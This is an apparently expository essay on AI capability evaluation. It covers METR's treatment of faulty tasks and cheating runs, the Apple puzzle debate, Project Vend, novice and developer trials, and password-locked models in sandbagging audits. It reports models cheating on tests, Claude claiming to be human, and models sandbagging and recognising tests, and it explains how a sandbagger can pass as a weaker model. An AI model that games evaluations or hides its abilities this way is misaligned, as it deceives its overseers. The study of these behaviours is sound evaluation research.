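Evaluators should usually leave broken tasks out of the score. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and 30 of its 50 failures are on broken ones. It has solved 50 of the 70 working tasks, or 71%. Counting the broken tasks as successes, as METR's guidelines allow, would give 80%. That is too high, because the model might well have failed some of those tasks even if they had worked.

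### What METR does now

METR still adjusts the scaffold on development tasks to prevent spurious failures, as in its 2024 procedure. For the test set, METR says it restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, repairs faulty tasks, checks that the model had enough tokens and looks for cheating. It no longer mentions counting spurious failures as successes.

For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and found seven problematic tasks. Some required tools or access the model did not have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR also used an automatic monitor to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers decided that the model had cheated in 14 of them.

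These two problems affect the score in opposite directions. Removing the faulty tasks raises the model's time horizon, while marking the cheating runs as failures lowers it. METR gives approximate 50% time horizons for all four combinations:

| | Cheating runs count as failures | Cheating runs count as successes |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 48 min |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | 5 h 15 min |

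METR's main result was 2 hours and 42 minutes, the lowest of the four. METR corrected for cheating but left the faulty tasks in, and reported the result excluding those tasks only as a check. This is almost the reverse of the 2024 guidelines, under which an evaluator would correct every failure caused by a faulty task.

The choice made little difference to METR's conclusion. METR was assessing whether the model or its near successors could pose a catastrophic risk, and it thought that even horizons approaching 20 hours would be too short for that. The faulty tasks also made little difference to comparisons between models, since removing them raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, 28%. But evaluators can't assume such choices are harmless, since METR (2026) found that the treatment of cheating alone moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270.

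METR later revised its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also added 73 tasks. The revised set did not raise every model's score. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new tasks and chance explain some of these changes, so they do not measure the effect of the repairs alone.

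### Which way the corrections run

METR called its own search for faulty tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked only at failed runs. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed, but the test wrongly fails ten of them and wrongly passes ten of the others, so the score is still 50%. An evaluator who reviews only the failures will correct the first ten mistakes and raise the score to 60%. Each correction is right, but the score is now too high because the ten wrongly passed runs still count as successes.

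METR's 2024 guidelines deliberately include this bias. Evaluators may use their judgement about which runs to exclude or repeat, but not in ways that lower the total score. METR treats a significant drop in the score after such changes as evidence that someone is manipulating the test. An evaluator can treat a failure as spurious just by judging that it has an easy, general fix. But if a success looks suspicious, METR recommends altering and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug or new human trials show that the task is much easier than people had thought. To exclude a task as memorised, the evaluator needs specific evidence beyond an unusually high score, such as long passages copied from an existing solution.

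METR's reason is that a developer may want its model to look less capable than it is. A company that needs a low score to release a model could dismiss each success as a fluke. The bias also makes sense given the purpose of the test, because a developer may take unnecessary precautions if METR overestimates a dangerous ability, but may release a model that can do serious harm if METR underestimates it.

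The same bias is a problem when people want to know how often a model will succeed in practice. A company choosing a model for its programmers, for example, would be badly misled by a figure that counts fixable failures as successes. The incentive to manipulate the score also changes, because a developer advertising its model wants a high score, and a rule that allows only upward corrections gives it room to exaggerate.

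An evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate has to examine successes as carefully as failures. One way is to give reviewers a random sample of both, without telling them how the scoring program marked each run. Even then, the evaluator should publish the uncorrected score alongside the corrected one. If 42 of 60 failures look spurious, readers need to know whether somebody fixed and reran those 42 or merely judged that the model could have succeeded.

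## Four failures blamed on poor elicitation

The best way to check whether bad testing caused a failure is to change the suspected cause and test again. In the four cases below, AI systems, or people using them, did worse in 2025 than earlier evidence had suggested. Each failure has a possible explanation other than a lack of ability in the AI, such as an impossible puzzle, missing tools or inexperienced users. In Meehl's scheme, anyone who accepts such an explanation is blaming an auxiliary assumption. The cases differ mainly in how well anyone tested the explanation afterwards.

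### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models had done well on mathematics and programming benchmarks, but the researchers suspected that some of the questions had appeared in the training data. They therefore used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. A model that had learned a general method on small puzzles should also solve larger ones.

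The Tower of Hanoi puzzle caused most of the later argument. A stack of *N* disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

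The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the main models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning on, solved five disks almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success rates fell to about zero beyond that. They also wrote less reasoning near the point of collapse than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the full solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

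In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published the same month, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead, arguing that long solutions hit output limits, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that it was a mistake to ask for each answer as a list of every move.

### The impossible puzzles

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. They came from River Crossing, in which several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet Apple's program had marked the models as failing.

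In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles. They replied that their main finding still stood, because most of the models had already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, ten times each. The model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but a boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size. It did worst on the version with five pairs and a boat for three, which has very few solutions.

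Gemini also had little trouble with the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models Apple tested failed. Both teams used the same puzzle and nearly the same prompts, so the difference probably comes from the models rather than the test.

### The output limit

Lawsen estimates that writing one Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out a full solution for 13 disks but cannot explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models stop writing before they have to. He cites an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

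Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that the models usually made a wrong move early on. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 moves of 1,023. Early stopping may explain some failures, but it can't explain these, because a model that stopped early would leave a list that was correct but incomplete. The researchers also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, so the hard limit no longer affects their results.

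Long answers may also fail because they offer more chances for a random slip. Models normally choose each token partly at random. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would have a 37% chance of getting 10,000 tokens in a row right. To test this, Apple's researchers turned off the randomness for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It still collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness on, it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles before collapsing at nine.

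A constant error rate per move does not fit the results either. If the first error with eight disks comes around move 50, Claude makes a mistake on about 2% of moves. At that rate it would solve the 31-move puzzle only about half the time (0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53). It solved that puzzle almost every time, so errors must become more frequent as the puzzles get larger.

### A few moves at a time

If answer length were the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a fixed number of moves per prompt, each time continuing from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

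In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) also used a program to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time, and the program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, even though they could see all their earlier moves. But this is only weak evidence about the reasoning models in Apple's study, because Su and colleagues ran each test only once and used models without long reasoning in this part of the experiment.

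Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a very different result. Their system completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, and asked for a single move in each call. The prompt gave the current position, the previous move and a correct strategy, but not the rest of the history. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

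If the model gives the right move with probability *p*, and every wrong answer is the same wrong move, the right move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

where *k* is the lead required. On short answers, the model made a mistake roughly once in a thousand moves. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, which gives a 99.9% chance of getting through all million moves. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues found some evidence for this. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice.

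Without voting, the model would have almost no chance of solving 20 disks, but with the same accuracy per move it would solve eight disks about 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.77). Short prompts and a supplied strategy would therefore probably have been enough to get a small model past the size at which Apple's reasoning models failed.

In the other experiments, neither change worked alone. Apple's researchers supplied the method but asked for the whole solution at once, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split up the work using prompts based on Apple's standard ones. Success may have required both changes, but this is uncertain because the three teams used different models.

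How much of the success belongs to the model is also debatable. The surrounding program carried the position from one call to the next and picked the winning answer, and the researchers supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues note that models most often suggest that plan themselves when they aren't given one. But the experiment did not test whether the model could come up with a plan and stick to it, only whether it could follow one it was given.

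### Why the drop looks sudden

A sudden drop in accuracy does not have to mean that a model's reasoning breaks down at a certain size. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model makes small errors in picking out the relevant parts of a text. These errors build up as the text gets longer, until one of them leads to a wrong token. The researchers derive a formula for accuracy with two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. When *q* is 2, their formula simplifies to

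accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the amount of text that the task requires the model to process. In the Tower of Hanoi, *c* grows in proportion to the number of moves. Suppose that *r* × *c*² equals 1 at seven disks. The formula then gives:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 63% |
| 8 | 255 | 22% |
| 9 | 511 | 6% |
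| 10 | 1,023 | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles *c*, which quadruples *r* × *c*². Accuracy therefore falls from 98% to 6% over three extra disks, even though the formula doesn't change at seven disks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with three models and about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. The formula matched the results closely in many cases, but was systematically off in some and failed completely in one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

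If the formula is right, Apple's researchers found a real weakness, but it is a gradual loss of precision over long texts. The noise rate also depends on the prompt, and Raju and Netrapalli give an example of a prompt that lowers it, so an evaluator could reduce the errors somewhat without changing the model.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen also changed the answer format, asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and says he could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical test.

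Apple's researchers replied that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. This is a fair objection, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But Lawsen also has a point, because anyone who needed the solution would let the model write a program. These models can probably solve 15 disks if the stated elicitation methods include programming, but a program is no evidence that a model can carry out hundreds of dependent steps in its own text. An evaluator could separate memory from reasoning by asking for a program that solves an unfamiliar variant of the puzzle.

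Later work on other puzzles suggests that the format can matter a lot for some models. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares asking a model for the answer directly with letting it work in stages, check its progress and correct itself. On 30 puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 tried both ways without extended reasoning, it solved none directly and nine in stages. With extended reasoning, the difference was much smaller. The model solved 24 of 84 puzzles directly and 28 in stages.

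The critics were therefore right about the impossible puzzles and about the largest Hanoi puzzles, which Apple's researchers removed, but their explanations don't account for the early wrong moves in puzzles with eight to 12 disks. The reasoning models Apple tested in 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even though a much simpler model could produce each move correctly when prompted for each one separately.

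### Anthropic's shop

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the prompt, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers through the company's chat system.

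The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked the model into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point the model claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business.

Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely happened because the model needed more scaffolding, such as better prompts and business tools. It also expected some of the problems to go away as models became more intelligent. The first explanation implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already have run the shop with better tools, while the second implies that it lacked a capability it needed.

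Some of the failures may have reflected the model's tendencies more than its abilities. A shopkeeper who gives a discount to anyone who asks may still be able to calculate the loss. The Decoder similarly concludes from the experiment that AI agents are often too friendly without strict guidelines. A stricter prompt might fix this, but so might different training, so the discounts alone do not show whether the problem lay in the prompt or the training.

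In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop finally made a profit, and weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on. The model was still open to manipulation and made legal errors.

Anthropic had changed both the tools and the model. It gave the shopkeeper software for keeping customer records, among other tools, and replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and its chart of profits combines all the locations. Anthropic notes that the phases were not completely separate, because it kept changing the set-up throughout.

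The improvement therefore fits both explanations. To distinguish them, Anthropic would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new models with the old tools. If the old model made a profit with the new tools, the scaffolding explanation would be right for that model. If the new models did and the old one didn't, that explanation would be wrong, at least for the tools Anthropic added. One shop per test would not be enough, since a few persistent customers could decide whether it made a profit. A simulated shop would let Anthropic run every combination many times, though simulated customers might be easier to refuse.

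### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the third case, the failure may have been due to the people using the models. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks that tested biological knowledge and the ability to develop and troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Researchers and policy experts worried that untrained people could use such models to acquire dangerous skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices either access to mid-2025 language models or only the internet. The main result was that four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

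With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit for this sequence of tasks, but not against a moderate one.

The researchers also estimated that, on a single task, people with the models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which group was which, but they added this estimate afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

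The two results may seem to conflict. Suppose the core sequence had three steps, and the models made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, whatever happened at the others. Completion would then be 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times as likely, or about 18% instead of 6.6%. The group with the models completed the sequence far less often than that. Either the gain per step was smaller, or it went mostly to people who would have got stuck at another step anyway.

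The trial's report gives several reasons why benchmark scores might not predict success in a laboratory. Benchmarks do not cover the hands-on skills that people learn only by doing the work. They also don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model, or whether they can apply its advice over a long, complicated task. Difficulty getting expert-level help is an elicitation explanation, but it concerns the novice's ability to elicit that help, not a trained evaluator's.

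Whether novices' poor questions are a fault in the test depends on the claim. They are a fault if the claim is that a model contains the knowledge needed for the work, because they make the model look less capable than it is. But if the claim is that giving a model to novices makes them more capable, their poor questions are part of what the trial was meant to measure. For a risk assessment, poor questions are partly a fault in the test, because a determined novice could practise for months or copy good prompts from someone else.

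The comparison between the two groups cannot show whether novices failed because they asked poor questions, had poor manual skills or received bad advice. Researchers could train a random half of the people given access to a model in how to question it. If the trained half did better, the untrained half had been missing help that the model could give. Independent experts could also read the conversations and record whether each novice asked about the problem that stopped them, whether the answer was right and whether the novice followed it.

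Another approach is to compare assisted novices with the model on its own. This is difficult in a laboratory, where someone has to do the physical work, but researchers at Anthropic did so in robotics. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, had to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. The team with Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than the team without it. Before the experiment, the researchers also checked whether the model could do the tasks by itself.

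If a model does better alone than with a novice, the novice is hindering it. If it fails alone but still helps a person, that person must be supplying something it lacks. The robotics experiment had only two teams, however, so one may simply have been better. It is also weak evidence about biology, where a mistake may not become visible for days.

### Developers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) recounts that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to speed them up.

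Poor elicitation may explain the slowdown, since developers who were still learning to use the tools might have got less out of them than practised users would. The tools were also changing quickly. Alternatively, AI may be least useful to people who already know a large, mature project well. If inexperience or the early tools caused the slowdown, it should shrink or disappear as users gained experience and the tools improved.

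METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows how AI changed the time needed for a task, so negative numbers mean that people worked faster with it:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
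| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated effect for the returning developers changed from time lost to time saved, which would fit the idea that better tools or more practice removed the slowdown. However, the later interval includes zero effect, and the ten developers who returned may have differed from those who did not. The experiment also cannot separate practice from better tools, because both changed over the same months.

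The results offer little support for the explanation about mature projects. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If the explanation were right, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but they appear to have gained less. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

A more serious problem is that more developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The missing developers probably include those who expected the most from AI.

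Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so leaving them out lowers the estimated speedup.

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 18.5%. If the developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving falls to 10.6%. If they hold back all 30, it falls to 5%. Assigning the submitted tasks at random does not solve this problem, because the developers choose what to submit before the assignment.

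Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR did not allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the ones they finished would make work without AI look faster than it was. The time records had also become less reliable, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked.

METR thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, and considers its data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase. Developers' own estimates of their gains are not a good substitute, because METR's first study found such estimates unreliable.

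METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI best, but they might not be tasks the developers would have chosen. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would reduce how selectively they choose tasks, but people might be even less willing to join. Neither design would show whether poor use of the tools caused the original slowdown. To test that, METR would have to keep the tools fixed and compare developers trained to use them with untrained developers.

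### How directly anyone tested the causes

Of the four cases, Apple's puzzles provide the most direct test of whether poor elicitation caused the failure. Several teams changed the suspected causes separately, and their results supported some explanations and counted against others. Project Vend provides the next most direct test. Anthropic improved the tools it had blamed and the shop did better, but the model also changed, so nobody can tell how much the tools contributed.

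METR's trial comes third because the second experiment repeated the measurement under conditions in which poor use of AI should have mattered less, but did not vary the developers' skill separately. The selection of developers and tasks also made even the size of the overall change uncertain. The biology trial comes last because it compared models with the internet and did not test whether better questions would have helped the novices.

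## Revealing a hidden ability or teaching a new one

If an evaluator has tried better prompts and tools and still suspects that a model has a hidden ability, they can train the model on the task. This is the strongest check on a claim that a model has a hidden ability, because training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. But training can also teach the model a new ability. If a model scores 20% before training and 60% after, the evaluator has to work out how much of that ability the model already had.

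Two people might fail a written exam in French for different reasons. One speaks French but thought the answers had to be in English, and the other has never studied the language. Seeing one correct answer might be enough for the first person to pass, but the second would need months of lessons.

Evaluators look for signs of whether training revealed an ability or taught a new one. One worked solution contains far too little information to teach programming, so if it produces a large gain, the model could probably program already. A jump in performance early in training also suggests a hidden ability, as does improvement on tasks the training didn't cover. The evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the gain is poor evidence of a hidden ability.

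*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a typical set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary, for example, would not be a reasonable test of translation, because the dictionary supplies part of the ability being tested. Demonstrations used in training may also supply part of the ability, but it is harder to tell how much.

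### Models with a locked ability

With an ordinary model, researchers can't check whether these kinds of evidence are reliable, because they don't know for certain whether an ability was there before training. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities in models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They used the password to measure what each model could do, then tried to recover that performance without it.

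Training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers, such as programming. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the type of task as well as on whether the model already had the ability, so an evaluator who needs 300 examples to raise a multiple-choice score can't conclude that the model was learning the subject from scratch.

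Training on problems from one area of mathematics also recovered the models' ability across all areas, about as well as training on a mixture did. This generally held even when the researchers locked each area with a different password, although transfer on MMLU varied by subject. Training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four main tasks, even though those answers could hardly have taught the model anything better than what it was already doing.

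Poor demonstrations often left much of the ability hidden. When the demonstrations came from an older, weaker model, scores often stayed well below the level reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. An evaluator who trains a model on mediocre solutions may therefore conclude that the model has reached its limit when it has only learned to imitate those solutions.

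Greenblatt and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results without showing it a solution. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model, imitating a very weak one, rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

The researchers added the lock late in training, which may have made it unusually easy to remove. To test this, they trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

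### Adding models with nothing to hide

Every model in that experiment had a hidden ability, so it could not measure how often an evaluator would wrongly suspect a model that had none. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this at UK AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless given a password, which had to raise the score on at least one test by at least ten points. The other three were benign. A blue team had to work out which models had hidden abilities.

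The red team was allowed to make the benign models look suspicious. It trained one to overuse double negatives, for example, and another to switch languages while reasoning. The blue team first had 160 person-hours in which it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

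| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look larger | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

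The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% to accuse a model and at most 50% to clear one. Even so, it concluded in the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. Better prompts helped Cedar less than they helped some benign models, and some benign models' scores rose even with prompts unrelated to the task. Automated transcript readers also raised false alarms. One treated Baobab's 49.9% score as a possible sign that the model had aimed for a middling result.

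The blue team blamed a failed prediction about the model Yew on the wrong cause. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to do better and became suspicious when Yew did not. Yew had no hidden ability, and the team was wrong to predict its performance from its apparent size.

In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The red team designed the final game to be harder. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such methods work in general.

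### How much of the gain was hidden ability

In the second phase, the blue team usually trained each model on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test. It did this many times and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose strongly, and the gains closely matched how much it had been underperforming on each test. This convinced the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging.

Oak's result was harder to interpret. The blue team ran out of time to train it on hacking tasks. When the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so an evaluator who treated the whole gain from training as deliberately hidden ability would have overestimated that ability almost threefold. The other 22 points must have come from something else, such as better use of the tools or something the model learned from the demonstration.

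Benign models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions after one demonstration, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The trusted reference model gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. Some of these gains may be due to luck, because the blue team kept the best of several trained versions of each model.

In a tic-tac-toe test, one example could teach a model everything it needed. After one demonstration, most models won or drew almost every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had seen. If the opponent had varied its play, a large gain would have been much better evidence that the model already knew how to play.

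Transfer from one kind of task to another was also an unreliable sign of a hidden ability. Training the trusted reference model on one programming example raised its score on the reasoning tasks by ten points, as much as training on a reasoning example did. That model had no locked ability, so transfer alone doesn't prove that a model was hiding one. A model can also hide an ability without showing transfer. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score.

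The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which raised no scores and lowered many. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had recovered hidden abilities this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that they often trained on data much closer to the tests.

Training on one demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models, even though the blue team struggled to identify them. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first detecting it. This makes sense for a safety test, where an ability that someone who stole the model could easily add matters as much as a hidden one. However, the training would not show whether a developer had deliberately concealed what its model could do.

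### Arguing that a model is not sandbagging

Sandbagging is an especially hard explanation to check when a model fails a test, because a model that sandbags well looks just like one that lacks the ability. Redwood Research describes three kinds of evidence a developer could use to argue that a model is probably not sandbagging.

One argument that a model won't underperform on purpose is that it can't work out how to. A prisoner whose warden says "try to escape so I can see how clever you are" would quickly see a reason to hold back. Redwood Research judged that the language models of the time were barely capable of such reasoning and probably could not do it reliably. Taylor and colleagues cite later experiments that weaken this argument, in which leading models recognised that they were being tested or adjusted their performance to match a weaker system. A developer could also train a model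 to underperform, as the red team did with Cedar, and the model would then not need to come up with a plan itself.

The trend across models is another kind of evidence. If each larger model has done better on a test and the newest does much worse, something may be wrong. It might be hard for a model to deliberately underperform by exactly the amount that keeps it on a smooth curve. But this evidence is useful only where the curve is already smooth. Forecasts of METR's time horizons have missed widely in both directions, so an evaluator would notice only a very large drop there.

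Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's results across tasks. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that solves hard problems and fails easy ones looks suspicious. If a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, those results stand out, but if it underperforms on many, its developer will probably train the behaviour away while trying to improve the model.

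The dilemma is weaker when nobody knows what a normal pattern looks like, as in unusual tasks like fooling a monitor. The auditing game showed another weakness, since Cedar produced a believable pattern by imitating a real model, while Yew's pattern looked suspicious even though it was that of a real small model.

If these arguments fail, the developer can train the model to perform better, but that works only if the training includes tasks on which the model performs below its ability. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training leaves out that task.

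The training must also reward the best performance the model is capable of. Training on human demonstrations may not do this, because the best strategy for a model can differ from the best one for a person. According to Redwood Research, AI agents on RE-Bench check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to work like people might make them worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it can only strengthen good attempts that the model makes, and a sandbagging model might never make any.

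Deliberately locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. Cedar and Oak had learned a fixed habit and may have had no wider aim. A model that reasoned about when to underperform might resist training more effectively, though its written reasoning might also reveal what it was doing.

### Success within *k* attempts

A similar question arises about abilities that nobody hid. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Some researchers think this teaches the model to reason, while others think it only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

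To find out what a model could do before this training, researchers often give it many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this measure *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

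| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With enough attempts, a model may score well on pass@*k* by doing little better than guessing. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options have a 94% chance of including the right answer. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one.

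Lucky guesses are a bigger problem on some tasks than others. A long program that passes all its tests is almost never a lucky guess, but on a mathematics problem, someone has to read the reasoning to tell whether the model solved it or guessed the answer.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

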